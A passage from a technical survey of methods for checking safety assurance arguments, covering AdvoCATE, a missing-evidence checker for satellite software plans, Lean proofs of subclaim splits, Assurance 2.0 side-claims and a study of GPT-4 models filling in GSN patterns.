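As Denney and Pai explain the formula, though, a goal passes if at least one route below it reaches evidence. R1.1 would pass because VM1.11 has results, even though VM1.12 has none. Engineers can write a stricter test in the same language that requires every branch to end in evidence. They can also require two independent forms of evidence for certain claims, which might reveal that one of two results is missing. Someone still has to decide which claims need that much support and assess the quality of the evidence, since the test only counts documents.

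AdvoCATE can also calculate measures of progress. One of the paper's examples, "developedClaimRatio", divides the number of goals marked as undeveloped by the total number of goals, so a high value means, despite the name, that much of the argument is unfinished. The ratio is accurate only if the goals are marked correctly, and it leaves out any goal that was never entered in the table.

Later versions of the tool hold more of the source material. NASA's *AdvoCATE User Guide* (2022) lists a requirements log with separate entries for verification methods and verification allocations, and a command that generates an argument from the log. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *AdvoCATE* page describes a single model that combines hazard analysis, requirements, arguments and verification documents. If engineers no longer have to prepare a separate table, they have fewer chances to miscopy RF.166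 as RG.166, but they still have to enter every requirement in the log and read the test reports.

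## A satellite software project checked for missing evidence

AdvoCATE generates an argument first, and engineers then search it for branches without evidence. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* (Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, 2018) presents a program that checks for missing evidence earlier, in a model of the engineers' working process. The engineers fill the gaps before another program generates the argument. In a development plan for satellite control software, the check found that two of five roles lacked evidence of the required qualifications.

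The three authors worked at Mälardalen University in Sweden as part of AMASS, a European research project. Their colleague Javed (2019) later added the detection code to the public repository of OpenCert, the project's assurance case editor.

### Arguing from the process

The main claim in a process-based argument is that people developed a system in the way a standard requires. The evidence covers who did each task, what qualified them to do it, which guidelines and tools they used, and what documents they produced. The claims in the level crossing argument were that train detection, road warning and obstacle detection are safe, whereas the claims in a process-based argument for the same crossing would be that competent engineers designed the software, tested each part and wrote up the results.

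The standard here is ECSS-E-ST-40C, which covers software for space systems. The European Space Agency, national space agencies and European industry associations maintain it jointly. It suits this kind of argument because it pairs nearly every requirement with an expected output. The current edition (ECSS, 2025) requires a detailed design for each software component, with design documents as the expected output. Developers must also test each unit of code against its requirements and produce test reports. Suppliers must provide a compliance matrix that documents conformance with each applicable requirement.

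Ul Muram and colleagues used the 2009 edition and focused on the clause about detailed design, coding, testing and integration. The 2025 change log lists no new or modified requirements in that clause.

The satellite argument concerns a plan. Its top claims are that the planned process complies with the standard, and the claims below are that the developers have planned each activity and task. An argument at this stage lets a certification body object before the developers start the work. The argument does not show that anyone later followed the plan, although the underlying generation method can also produce arguments about completed work.

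### Collecting and matching the evidence

Engineers first describe their process in EPF Composer, a program for modelling how a team works. The process consists of phases, which contain activities, which contain tasks. Each task has roles, such as a software architect, and work products, such as a design document. A task may also have guidelines and instructions for using a tool. Engineers put the requirements in a separate part of the model and can import the space standard's requirements from a spreadsheet.

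Ul Muram and colleagues then use three algorithms:

1. **Collect the evidence.** The program starts at the top of the process and follows the links down through phases, activities and tasks. Where an element has evidence details, such as a list of skills under a role, the program splits them into separate entries and stores them.
2. **Collect the requirements.** It goes through the requirements and their sub-requirements in the same way and stores what each one asks for.
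3. **Compare them.** A requirement and an evidence entry match if they have the same name and the same content. If they do not match, the program reports the omitted information and recommends a way to supply it.

The published outline of the comparison cannot be exactly what the program runs. It compares every evidence entry with every requirement and reports each pair that differs. Taken literally, it would report an omission whenever it compared the architect's certificates with the team leader's requirements. The results in the paper fit a check that begins with the requirements. If *R* is the set of requirements and *E* the set of evidence entries, the program should report

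{*r* ∈ *R* | there is no *e* ∈ *E* with name(*e*) = name(*r*) and content(*e*) = content(*r*), and *r* has no rationale}.

The last condition matters because engineers are allowed to omit evidence if they explain why. The paper's description of the method relies on recognising these explanations, but the outline has no step for doing so.

The finished report lists which elements have enough information and which do not. Engineers correct the model and rerun the check until it finds no more problems.

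### Turning the process into claims

Another program then converts the corrected model into an argument. The York group's program finds its claims in a design model. This one finds them in the breakdown of the work, using fixed rules. The examples in the last column are illustrations:

| In the process model | In the argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The standard that the process follows | Context | ECSS-E-ST-40C |
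| A phase, activity or task | Claim | "The detailed design of each component has been planned" |
| The roles, work products, guidelines and tool instructions of a task | Strategy | Argument over the roles in the design task |
| A competence that a role requires | Subclaim | "The control engineer has a degree in engineering" |
| Evidence attached to a role, work product, guideline or tool instruction | Solution | A degree certificate |

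A branch of the argument runs from a phase through its activities and tasks to the people involved, and ends in their certificates. If the model contained no certificate for the control engineer's degree, the program would have no evidence to put at the end of that branch. Running the check first is meant to prevent this.

### Five roles on a satellite project

The example is the software for an attitude and orbit control subsystem, which several telecommunications satellites use. Attitude control keeps a satellite pointing in the right direction, and orbit control keeps it in the right position.

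The space standard does not specify the skills each role needs, so Ul Muram and colleagues adapted the architect's skills from EN 50128, a European standard for railway software. For the other four roles, they used industrial requirements for developing this kind of control software.

| Role | Result of the check | Recommended repair |
|---|---|---|
| Software architect | Sufficient | None |
| Assembly, integration and test engineer | Sufficient | None |
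| Software verification and validation manager | Sufficient | None |
| Control engineer | No evidence of a university degree or of experience with Linux, Matlab and Satsim | Add certificates for the missing items, or a rationale for leaving them out |
| Development team leader | No evidence at all, and no rationale | Add certificates for four skills |

The control engineer lacked only part of what the role required. The role also called for several years' experience in designing, analysing and simulating such control systems, an excellent knowledge of sensors, computers and actuators, and experience of assembling and testing the subsystem. The program did not report any of these as missing. A reviewer who saw a long list of skills under the engineer's name could easily have assumed it was complete.

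For the team leader, the program recommended evidence of managing the control software team for the Electra project, experience with Matlab and its companion program Simulink, knowledge of methods for analysing and testing designs, and "good analytical and problem-solving skills". The last item seems hard to certify, and managing the software team looks more like part of the job than a qualification for it.

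Ul Muram and colleagues report that changing the process model removed both gaps and that a second run found no more. They do not specify which items the engineers supported with certificates and which, if any, they explained with a rationale. It is also unclear whether the gaps came from a real project's records or were part of the demonstration. The example shows that the program can find a missing entry, but not how often real plans have such gaps or whether a human reviewer would have missed these two. The researchers say that automation saves time and money but give no measurements of either.

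### What "free from the fallacies" can mean

The check supports only the claim that every requirement in the model has either a matching entry or a rationale. The paper draws a much broader conclusion, that the generated arguments are "free from the fallacies" and justify the claim that the evidence is sufficient to meet the standard's requirements.

Greenwell and colleagues defined omission of key evidence by what an argument needs to be valid, but the program can only compare an argument's evidence with what somebody has listed. In the satellite example, the result depended mainly on that list. If the modellers had entered only the requirements of the space standard, the program would have had no competences to check for, and the team leader's empty record would have passed.

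The paper's motivating example has the same difficulty. An engineer uses model checking, in which a computer explores the states a design can reach, but has had too little training in formal methods and misses faults. The program would report the missing training only if somebody had made such training a requirement of the role.

Standards also change. In 2025, ECSS added a requirement to analyse the vulnerabilities that remain in the chosen software architecture and produce a list of them. A project that had modelled all of the 2009 edition could pass the check without that list. Projects may also tailor the standard by dropping requirements that do not suit them. If they drop one by mistake, the program will not check for the evidence that requirement calls for.

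Comparing text causes both false warnings and missed gaps. Suppose the requirement for an engineer is "university degree in engineering" and the evidence entry is "MSc in aerospace engineering". An exact comparison would report a gap where none exists. This kind of error takes a few minutes to resolve. But the quickest way to remove the warning is to copy the requirement's wording into the evidence field, and the program's recommendation supplies that wording. The entry would then match whether or not the engineer had a degree.

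Ul Muram and Javed later developed a different tool, ATTEST, which processes the language of assurance cases. According to *LLMs as Judges*, the tool prepares the text, searches it for patterns, analyses the information and updates the case. More flexible language processing might identify an MSc as a degree but could not establish that the person holds one.

Even a genuine certificate may prove little, since a Matlab certificate, for example, could come from a two-day course that the engineer took ten years ago. The same problem affects documents, although the satellite example reports results only for roles. ECSS specifies what unit tests must cover, including values just below, at and just above each boundary, inputs outside the permitted range, and every error case in the design. Someone would have to read the report to discover that the testers had skipped half of these, because the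 check would only look for an entry called "unit test report".

A rationale needs the same scrutiny. "The engineer has used equivalent software for eight years" might be a good reason to accept a missing Matlab certificate, while "certificate not available" is not. The paper describes no way for the program to tell them apart.

The method also does not look for counter-evidence, which Ul Muram and colleagues leave to future work. If a control engineer had every certificate on the list but also a record of serious mistakes on the last satellite, the program would still report that the evidence was sufficient.

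Within these limits, the check is useful. Large projects have many roles and documents, and people make mistakes when they compare long lists by hand. Finding a missing qualification during planning also leaves time to train or hire someone.

### A qualified team and an unsafe satellite

The satellite may still be unsafe even if the evidence is complete and genuine, the team later follows the plan exactly, and every claim about the process is true. For example, a well-qualified engineer could misread a sensor's sign convention, so that the software turns the satellite away from its target instead of towards it. The unit tests would pass if the tester relied on the same misreading.

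In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) argued that certification focused on process can never give enough confidence that a product is safe. They used a baby walker as an example. If regulators certified baby walkers as they usually certify software, they would examine the manufacturer's development process, list of materials, test plan and test results. In practice, a regulator tests the walker itself. One test measures the force needed to tip it when it stops against an obstacle, and another simulates a child leaning over the side. Wassyng and colleagues found it strange that regulators relied on generic process standards for something as critical as a pacemaker.

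Testing the product can also leave gaps. As they acknowledged, the two tipping tests would have been useless for determining whether a baby in a walker would fall down unprotected stairs. Regulators later added tests with the walker in motion, and Canada eventually banned baby walkers. The first tests could have been complete by the standard of the day and still lacked the most important evidence.

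This objection applies less to the space standard than to a purely procedural standard. ECSS requires tests for each requirement in the software's technical specification, including tests under stress and in a representative operating environment. Developers may substitute analysis, inspection or a design review only if they can justify not testing. A compliant project should therefore have a good deal of evidence about its product.

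Evidence about the process still matters because it affects how far to trust evidence about the product. A report of a thousand successful tests is weaker evidence if the tester did not understand the software or ran an old version. The control engineer's missing experience with Matlab would matter most if the safety case relied on simulations the engineer ran in Matlab. An argument that connected the qualification with those simulations would show why the certificate was needed, so a reviewer could judge whether it was good enough.

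Wassyng and colleagues describe a review of the software that shuts down the reactors at the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada. When engineers redesigned the software, they agreed with the regulator in advance what documents they would deliver, including mathematical descriptions of the required behaviour and a verification of the design against them. After the work was complete, the regulator chose a slice of the system, and the reviewers went through it in detail. The agreed list made missing documents easy to notice, and the walkthrough tested whether the contents were right.

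### Rules for faulty reasoning

In an earlier attempt at automatic detection, Yuan and colleagues examined the claims in an argument and the steps between them. They began with the whole-airspace study that Greenwell and colleagues had also reviewed. They read it, counted its frequent terms and built a small logical vocabulary. In this vocabulary, the claim "system x is safe" becomes isSafe(system(x)), and a condition under which the claim holds can be added. Other expressions represent claims that a process meets a standard or that one system resembles another.

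They proposed ways to detect six fallacies. To find a circular argument, for example, a program follows the supporting claims and looks for one that repeats the conclusion. To find an appeal to an improper authority, it looks up the cited standard in a database that lists each authority's field of competence.

The rule for faulty analogy looks for a missing premise. An engineer might argue that a new rocket is safe because it resembles an older, safe one. Leaving out conditions, the argument is

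isAlike(*x*, *y*) ∧ isSafe(*y*) ⇒ isSafe(*x*).

The program would detect that nothing in the argument addresses the differences between the rockets. Yuan and colleagues think the argument is more convincing with another premise, isMinor(differenceOf(*x*, *y*)), which states that the differences are minor. They suggest that a faulty analogy of this kind may have caused the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

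Ul Muram and colleagues point out that this detector depends on keywords stored in a database and does not cover omission of key evidence. Yuan and colleagues did leave the fallacy of that name to future work, but their rule for fallacious composition, one form of omission, looks for a claim about interactions between components. It could therefore detect that the crossing argument lacks such a claim. The Swedish program could do so only if somebody had listed an interaction analysis as a requirement.

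The logical rules, in turn, would not reveal that the team leader had no certificates, because they do not list the evidence a role needs. The two methods therefore complement each other. Checking the reasoning requires more preparation, though, because the detector works only on claims written in its logical vocabulary, which came from a single air traffic study. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not adequately evaluated their method.

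An author can also satisfy the rules with a false premise. Adding the premise that two rockets differ only in minor ways removes the warning about faulty analogy, even if one rocket flies a very different trajectory. As with the copied degree requirement, the program checks only whether a statement is present, not whether it is true.

Yuan and colleagues built their detector into DiaSAR, a tool in which an author and an independent reviewer take turns. They left some of this work to the reviewer, who can question a claim or attach a counter-argument to it.

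## Proving in Lean that no subclaim is missing

The rules that Yuan and colleagues wrote check for particular missing premises, such as a claim about interactions. A proof that a reasoning step is valid rules out every missing premise at that step, including ones nobody thought to look for. From 2020 to 2023, researchers at the University of Toronto developed a way to write such proofs for safety arguments in Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every line follows from what came before it.

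In *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021) wanted to find and check the deductive steps that safety case authors rely on, usually without saying so. They did not try to prove whole safety cases, and they describe full formalisation as neither realistic nor desirable. People with very different backgrounds have to read a safety case, and much of its reasoning is inductive, as when an author argues that errors are unlikely enough to accept.

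### Splitting a claim into subclaims

The Toronto group writes a claim as a set *X* and a property *P*, and takes it to mean

∀*x* ∈ *X*, *P*(*x*),

or "every *x* in *X* has property *P*". At the level crossing, *X* might be all the vehicles that ever get stuck between the barriers, and *P*(*x*) might be "obstacle detection raises a barrier for *x*".

A strategy replaces a claim *C* with subclaims *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. The group calls it deductive if and only if

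(*C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ … ∧ *C*ₙ) ⇒ *C*.

This is the usual test of a valid step, written as a formula. Lean can check the implication without information about whether the subclaims are true.

An author can keep the set and break the property into simpler ones. The claim about raising a barrier could become two subclaims: obstacle detection senses every stuck vehicle, and it raises a barrier for every stuck vehicle that it senses. The step is deductive if the simpler properties imply the original one for each vehicle:

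*P*₁(*x*) ∧ … ∧ *P*ₙ(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*).

Without the subclaim about raising a barrier, the implication would fail, because a detector could sense a vehicle and do nothing.

Alternatively, the author can keep the property and divide the set, for instance by arguing separately about cars and lorries. Both subclaims could then be true while the detector ignored a motorcycle. To prove that this kind of split is deductive, the author also has to show that the parts cover the whole set:

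*X* ⊆ *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂ ∪ … ∪ *X*ₙ.

Splitting by property needs no such proof, because every subclaim is still about all of *X*. So the group's Lean theorem for splitting by domain has a condition, "complete", that the theorem for splitting by property lacks.

Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, prove that the parent claim follows from the subclaims if the parts cover *X*. Any *x* in *X* then belongs to at least one part, *X*ₖ. By the subclaim for *X*ₖ, everything in that part has property *P*, so *x* has it too. Every *x* in *X* therefore has *P*, which is the parent claim.

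The parts may overlap, and the proof fails only if they leave a gap. The company in the ALARP example left a gap between "negligible" and "tolerable" risks. Its engineers would have to prove in Lean that every possible level of risk falls into one of the three classes, and they would fail because a hazard expected to cause three deaths in a million years falls into none.

*PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) prints the covering condition the wrong way round, requiring every part to lie inside *X*. A split of vehicles into cars and lorries would pass that test, because all cars and lorries are vehicles, even though it omits motorcycles. This is presumably a misprint, since the 2025 article has the condition the right way round, but a check copied from the 2024 formula would not detect such omissions.

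### A vending machine that gives away drinks

The worked example in the 2021 slides is a vending machine. An engineer draws it as a labelled transition system, a diagram of states joined by arrows, with an event on each arrow. A route through the diagram is a path, one possible history of the machine. The parent claim is that payment precedes restart on every path, and the engineer wants to support it with two subclaims:

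- there is no serving before payment;
- serving precedes restart.

This looks right, because if nobody gets a drink before paying, and the machine restarts only after serving a drink, somebody must have paid before it restarts.

Whether the step is deductive depends on what "precedes" and "before" mean. Murphy and colleagues supplied about 30 ready-made properties from a catalogue by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett so that engineers would not have to write Lean. In that catalogue, "*a* precedes *b*" means that *b* does not happen until *a* has happened, and never happens if *a* never does. Logicians write this as ¬*b* W *a*, where W stands for "weak until". "No *a* before *b*" means only that if *b* happens, *a* does not happen earlier. If *b* never happens, the statement is automatically true.

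Now consider a machine that serves a drink, restarts, and repeats this forever without taking any money:

| Claim | What happens on the path "serve, restart, …" | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No serving before payment | Payment never happens, so the condition does not apply | Yes |
| Serving precedes restart | The machine serves before it first restarts | Yes |
| Payment precedes restart (parent) | The machine restarts and nobody has paid | No |

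Both subclaims are true of this machine and the parent is false, so they do not establish the parent. A particular vending machine might still satisfy all three claims because its design allows no free drinks, but a proof of the step would then have to use that fact as well as the two subclaims.

The missing subclaim is that payment happens. One of the group's own lemmas states that if there is no *S* before *P*, *and P happens at some point*, then *P* precedes *S*. With the missing subclaim as an added premise, this lemma proves that payment precedes serving. Another lemma, that "precedes" is transitive, then links payment to serving and serving to restart. An engineer who tried to build the proof from these lemmas without the subclaim would finish with one goal still open, "payment happens".

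Adding the missing subclaim makes the step valid, but the subclaim has to hold on every path, including one on which nobody ever uses the machine. It fails there, so the argument would be deductive with a false premise. A better repair is to replace "no serving before payment" with "payment precedes serving". An unused machine satisfies this version, and the parent claim follows by transitivity alone. The two phrases are so close in English that few reviewers would notice the substitution.

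Murphy and colleagues also write the first subclaim in the slides as "absent.before pay serve". Their lemma puts the event that must be absent first, so this means "no payment before serving", the reverse of what a vending machine needs. The free-drink machine satisfies this version too. Adding the premise that payment happens would not repair it, because the path "serve, restart, pay" satisfies all three subclaims and still violates the parent claim. Lean would reject any proof of the faulty step, but it would not flag the reversed subclaim itself, which is a well-formed statement.

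### From templates to ForeMoSt

The Toronto group began in 2020 with templates. For each kind of split, they proved the conditions under which it is deductive, so that engineers could reuse the result. Viger, Murphy and colleagues point out in *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* that engineers can still make mistakes when they fill in a valid template, and that somebody has to review the completed template by hand. The group therefore extended its assurance case editor, MMINT-A, to convert informal claims into Lean properties and generate a proof for each argument. They tried it on two safety case studies from the literature.

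The editor's proof search starts from the form of the parent claim. For a claim such as "*P* precedes *Q*", the program goes through the subclaims one at a time and tries lemmas that could connect each to the parent. It then gives the engineer a complete or partial proof. A proof may be partial because a subclaim is missing, as with the vending machine, or because the library lacks a suitable lemma. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that a step is invalid, but a counterexample such as the free-drink machine does.

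By 2023 the group had developed the method into ForeMoSt, a framework that lets engineers work at a level between Lean's language and their own. Its evaluation again used case studies from the literature, including an infusion pump. The researchers reported that ForeMoSt could extend and validate published safety arguments, support arguments about systems with large models, and handle more than one type of model. These results do not show how often practising engineers write invalid steps, or whether finding those steps in Lean takes less effort than another round of ordinary review.

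The framework's proofs also rest on simplifications. For systems made of several communicating components, the group's Lean definitions treat time as a series of separate steps and assume synchronous communication, in which the sender and receiver act together. In such a model of European airspace, a controller's handover message could never arrive late, so engineers could prove every step of the argument and still miss a collision at the boundary caused by a late message.

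### An infusion pump in 36 versions

An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids to a patient at a controlled rate. From 2005 to 2009, US regulators received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and there were 87 recalls. According to the PRECISE Center's *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices*, manufacturers need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a pump, and assurance cases have become an accepted way to communicate with the regulator.

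After ForeMoSt, the Toronto group used a pump for a separate case study, in *PLACIDUS*. A company may sell many versions of one product, and writing a separate safety case for each takes too long. Murphy and colleagues started from an existing model of a generic pump and marked six features as optional. The model permits 36 of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and the group wanted one argument to cover all 36.

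The top claim is that once an alarm goes off, the pump gives no dose until someone clears the alarm. The argument proceeds as follows:

1. A search program finds every alarm state in the model and records which versions of the pump have it.
2. The tool adds claims that the search request describes alarm states correctly and that the search program returns everything matching the request, along with a claim that the safety property holds for each alarm found.
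3. The tool splits this last claim into one subclaim for each alarm. The covering condition holds automatically, because every item on the list gets its own subclaim, and the group proved this in Lean for all 36 versions together.
4. For the alarm that signals an excessive dose rate, a model checker explored the pump's possible states and found no violation in any version with rate monitoring.

The York group's program also took its list of components from a model, and could omit one, such as "bypass", without reporting the omission. The Toronto argument explicitly claims that the search finds the right things, which a reviewer can challenge. This is an improvement, but it works only for alarms in the model. If the engineers forgot to model the alarm for air in the line, the search would correctly return every alarm state in the model, Lean would accept the covering proof, and nobody would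 have checked whether the pump keeps infusing with air in the tube.

The pump argument is only partial. Murphy and colleagues had yet to supply evidence for several claims, including the claim that the model checker's formula means the same as the English requirement. They had also verified the templates by hand in advance, because the editor could not yet run Lean while an engineer worked. They describe the case as narrow and designed to demonstrate their method, and they call for further trials, ideally with assurance engineers from industry.

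A safety case must also be updated when the product changes. In their 2025 article, Murphy and colleagues extend the pump study to changes in the product line. When engineers alter the model, the tool identifies which parts of the argument the change may have invalidated, and for which versions. If the engineers at the crossing had kept such a model, the tool would have flagged the old list of two functions for revision when they added obstacle detection.

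### What remains outside the proof

Murphy and colleagues define an assurance case as "supported" if every step is deductive and every item of evidence is adequate for its claim. They prove that if a case is supported, its top claim follows. A case with a branch that stops at an undeveloped claim cannot be supported, so this definition is stricter than structural conformance to a pattern that permits zero results.

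Half of this definition, however, concerns evidence, and the mathematics does not establish whether evidence is adequate. The group assumes that a person or program can always decide that. In the crossing argument, that means deciding whether a test plan shows that obstacle detection works. If a reviewer mistakenly accepts the plan, the case counts as supported, and every proof in it remains correct.

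A formal claim may also fail to capture what people care about. Suppose the engineer repairs the vending machine argument and proves that payment precedes restart. The path "pay, serve, restart, serve, restart" satisfies this claim because a payment comes before every restart, but the second customer gets a free drink. "Precedes" requires only one earlier payment, while an owner who read only the English sentence would probably expect one payment per drink.

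Researchers who work with Isabelle, another proof checker, make this link between English and logic part of the argument. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) takes a security requirement for Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area. The requirement is written in English, but Isabelle can check only formulas, so a separate piece of argument has to justify treating the proven formula as support for the requirement. Two of the claims in that piece will usually rest on an informal account of how engineers did the work. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) gives a later version of the case, which states as an assumption that the formalisation is valid. The file also records who carried out the proof, when, and with which version of Isabelle, so a reviewer can trace the proof but still has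 to judge the assumption.

The model may differ from the machine, too. The engineers could write a correct proof about a diagram in which the vending machine's coin sensor always works. If the real sensor registers a metal washer as a coin, the proof does not apply to that machine. The Nimrod safety case described a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have, and a formal model based on the same description would have included that system too.

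### Side-claims in ordinary language

An author can state the covering condition without using a proof checker. In Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining assurance cases, authors write claims in ordinary language but are asked to make the reasoning between them deductive wherever they can. A reasoning step usually has a side-claim as well as subclaims, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* that the side-claim typically states the conditions that make the step deductive. The subclaims and the side-claim together should then entail the parent claim.

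For the obstacle detector, a step might look like this:

- **Parent claim:** Obstacle detection senses every vehicle stuck between the barriers.
- **Subclaims:** It senses every stuck car. It senses every stuck lorry.
- **Side-claim:** Every vehicle that can get stuck is a car or a lorry.

The side-claim is the covering condition in plain English. A reviewer needs no logic to read it and think of a motorcycle.

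Bloomfield and Rushby also use side-claims to state that a property of the whole follows from the same property of its parts. In the crossing argument, the author would have to write "The control system is safe whenever train detection, road warning and obstacle detection are each safe". Anyone who knew that a train can arrive before the barriers are down could object. Reviewers can spot a false sentence more easily than a missing interaction claim, although a hurried reviewer can still approve one.

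One of their examples of a side-claim is that the subclaims partition the parent claim. A partition has no gaps and no overlaps, so this is stricter than the Toronto condition. Overlaps don't invalidate a deduction, but they matter when adding probabilities. If an author adds the risk from "vehicles at night" to the risk from "lorries", lorries at night are counted twice and the total is too high. A gap is more dangerous because it makes the total too low.

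Some steps have no honest side-claim that would make them deductive. For example, the step from "we have dealt with all the hazards we found" to "the system is safe" can be made deductive only if the author is willing to state that there are no other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to mark such steps as inductive and take special care with them.

They also separate what an item of evidence *is* from what it *means*. For the obstacle detector, "The detector sensed the vehicle in all 1,000 trials" would be the measured claim, and "The detector senses any vehicle at any hour" the useful claim that the author wants to draw from it. To judge how far evidence *E* supports a claim *C*, they suggest measures such as one due to the statistician I. J. Good:

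log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)].

The measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a working detector would pass the trials with probability 0.95 and a faulty one with probability 0.1. The ratio is 9.5, and its logarithm to base 10 is about 0.98. For the test plan, the two probabilities are practically equal, because engineers write the plan before anyone knows whether the detector works. The ratio is about 1 and its logarithm about 0, so the plan gives the claim practically no support. The probabilities are a matter of judgement, but a reviewer who estimated them even roughly would see that a plan is the wrong kind of document.

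### The case against formal arguments

People proposed checking safety arguments by machine before the Toronto work. Graydon found the idea in a 1992 description of an editing tool, and Rushby examined it at length in *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010). Rushby hoped that calculation could take over some of the reviewing so that experts could focus on the parts that need their judgement. He added that this would be worthwhile only if unsound reasoning is a significant problem in real safety cases. He suspected that it might be, because theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own proofs.

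Graydon surveyed the research in 2015 to see whether anyone had shown a benefit from formalising assurance arguments. He searched four digital libraries and selected 20 papers that proposed some way of formalising safety, security or similar arguments. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion. None of the 20 provided substantial evidence of any benefit. Graydon selected the papers alone and looked at only the first 60 results of the largest searches, so he may have missed some. But if the literature contained good evidence, some of it would probably have appeared in the 20 papers. He credited only Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis that needed testing.

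Graydon also thought formalising an argument could do harm. Managers use a safety case when they change how people operate a system, and engineers use it when they modify the system years later. Software engineers learn symbolic logic at university, but mechanical engineers, managers and safety assessors may not. Formalising the argument makes the system less safe if these readers misunderstand it and make more dangerous mistakes than the proof checker prevents.

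A proof checker also processes symbols without regard to their meanings. In Graydon's example, a short program is given the facts that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and the program derives that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river. He made the same point about the covering condition before the Toronto group published theirs, noting that a proof checker cannot determine whether a set includes all the real things it is meant to represent. An author can make the next step deductive by turning "we looked for hazards properly" into "we have found all the hazards", but this only moves the doubt to a different claim.

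The Toronto group partly addresses the problem of readership by formalising only selected steps, leaving the rest of the argument in English, and letting engineers choose properties from a menu. Rushby (2014), in *Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation*, had already distinguished two purposes of an assurance case, reasoning and communication, and argued that the reasoning should approach the standard of a mathematical proof. On this view, a case can contain a formal version for the computer and a readable one for people. The two versions then have to agree, and the swapped words in "absent.before pay serve" show how easily they can differ. Side-claims avoid this problem because they exist only in English, but a person must then judge whether the step is deductive.

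The benefit is harder to judge. The vending machine example may support Rushby's suspicion, since even specialists put an invalid step with only two subclaims on a slide. But it also supports Graydon's worry that formalising an argument can introduce mistakes. Most people would take "no serving before payment" to forbid free drinks. On that reading the English argument is valid, and the gap appeared only when someone replaced the phrase with a formal definition.

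Graydon proposed experiments to settle the matter. In one, a group of volunteers would review an argument for every kind of fallacy, while another group would leave the purely formal ones to a machine. Researchers would compare the time each group took and count the formal fallacies that people missed. Another experiment would give formal and informal versions of the same argument to readers from different professions and measure how quickly and how well they understood it. The Toronto case studies do not test either question, because the researchers applied the method themselves and had no comparison group.

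The effort of writing proofs, another of Graydon's concerns, has fallen a great deal since 2015 because AI systems can now write many Lean proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a system that divides theorems much as a safety engineer splits claims. An AI model first tries to prove a theorem directly. If it fails, the system proposes a division into smaller goals and attempts each one, using Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs and dividing goals again where necessary. It then combines the finished parts, and Lean checks that they prove the original theorem. This check fails if a necessary subgoal is missing.

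An engineer who knows little Lean could use such a system to find out in minutes that the vending machine argument needs another premise. The engineer would still have to choose between "payment happens" and "payment precedes serving", and notice that neither guarantees one payment for each drink.

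## Language models that fill in patterns and grade the result

AdvoCATE and the York group's program fill in a pattern from tables or models that engineers have prepared in a fixed format. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can work from ordinary text instead. In *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models* (2025), Odu, Belle and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, write whole arguments from patterns. Both models are now far behind the best available, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The scoring method still matters because a much better model could score well and still omit a claim that the conclusion needs.

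### A pattern written as rules

Most of the researchers worked at York University in Toronto, which has no connection with the University of York, where GSN began. They first translated each pattern from a diagram into predicates, short logical statements about its elements and links. Part of the crossing's pattern, written in a similar style, might read:

- Goal(G1, "{System X} is safe")
- SupportedBy(G1, S1)
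- HasMultiplicity(S1, G2, 1 of *)

The first line defines a goal with a blank to fill in. The second puts a strategy, S1, beneath that goal. The third allows one or more copies of G2, the goal "{Function Y} is safe", beneath S1. Denney and Pai's algorithm applies such rules mechanically, so its output has to follow them, whereas a language model is given the rules as part of its instructions and its output may not follow them.

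Odu and colleagues found five published cases that came with patterns. All five were partial, because companies rarely release complete cases. One, labelled DeepMind, served as a worked example. The models had to recreate the other four, which concerned ACAS Xu (a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft), BlueROV2 (an underwater robot), a patient-controlled infusion pump and an instant-messaging server.

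In one condition the models had no pattern and no other help. In the other eight they had the rules, either alone or with some combination of an explanation of GSN, information about the system, and the worked example. Each of the two models ran five times on each of four systems, which produced 320 arguments across these eight conditions.

### What the scores measured

The researchers compared each argument with the published one, which they called the ground truth. They used three measures, on which an identical text scores 1:

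- **Exact match** rewards text that reproduces the reference word for word.
- **BLEU**, a measure from machine translation, rewards short sequences of words that also occur in the reference.
- **Semantic similarity** compares meanings, so a paraphrase can still score well.

Without a pattern, no median exact match exceeded 0.05. The models listed elements in no clear order and invented types that GSN does not have, such as "Inference". With the rules, scores rose sharply. These are GPT-4o's median scores in three of the nine conditions, with exact match first and semantic similarity second:

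| System | No pattern | Rules only | Rules, system information and worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.04 / 0.23 | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.92 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.92 |
| Infusion pump | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.22 / 0.73 |
| Messaging server | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 0.54 | 0.10 / 0.71 |

For three of the four systems, GPT-4o had a higher exact match when its instructions contained no information about the system and no example. A safety argument written without facts about the system should be worthless, so exact match cannot be measuring the argument's quality. One likely explanation is that much of an instance's wording comes directly from the pattern. For ACAS Xu, the researchers completed the top of the reference themselves by replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu".

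The models' training data may also have included the answers, since it ran into 2023 and all the cases were public by then. Odu and colleagues hoped that rewriting the patterns as predicates would make them unfamiliar, but they did not disguise the published arguments.

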